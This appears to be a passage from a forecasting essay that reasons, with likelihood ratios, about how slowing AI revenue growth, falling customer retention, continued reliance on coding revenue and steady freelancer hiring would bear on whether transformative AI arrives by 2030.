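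Suppose such a slowdown has a 5% chance if the claim is true and a 25% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Someone who gave transformative AI by 2030 a 50% chance would lower it to 17%, and someone who started at 10% would drop to about 2%. Anthropic's projection for 2028 implies growth of about 75% a year, so a slowdown this sharp would probably mean the company had missed a cautious forecast.

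Revenue can grow slowly for reasons other than weak AI progress. If prices fell by two-thirds while customers bought four times as much AI work, revenue would rise by only a third. Before treating slow revenue growth as evidence against transformative AI, a forecaster should therefore check how much work the models are doing, whether companies have spare computing capacity, and how far the models on sale lag behind the best ones.

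A fall in spending by existing customers would be harder to explain away. If Anthropic's net revenue retention fell from about 900% to below 100% while prices were steady and chips were plentiful, customers who knew the product well would have decided they had bought too much of it.

AI companies' continued dependence on coding would also count against transformative AI being near. Suppose that at the end of 2028 most of their revenue still came from coding, and AI agents completed most projects in tests like the Remote Labor Index, but clients still hired as many freelancers at the same pay. Slow adoption would be a weak explanation, because clients choose a freelancer for each project and could switch to AI without reorganising anything. More likely, freelancers would be doing something for clients that the tests had left out.
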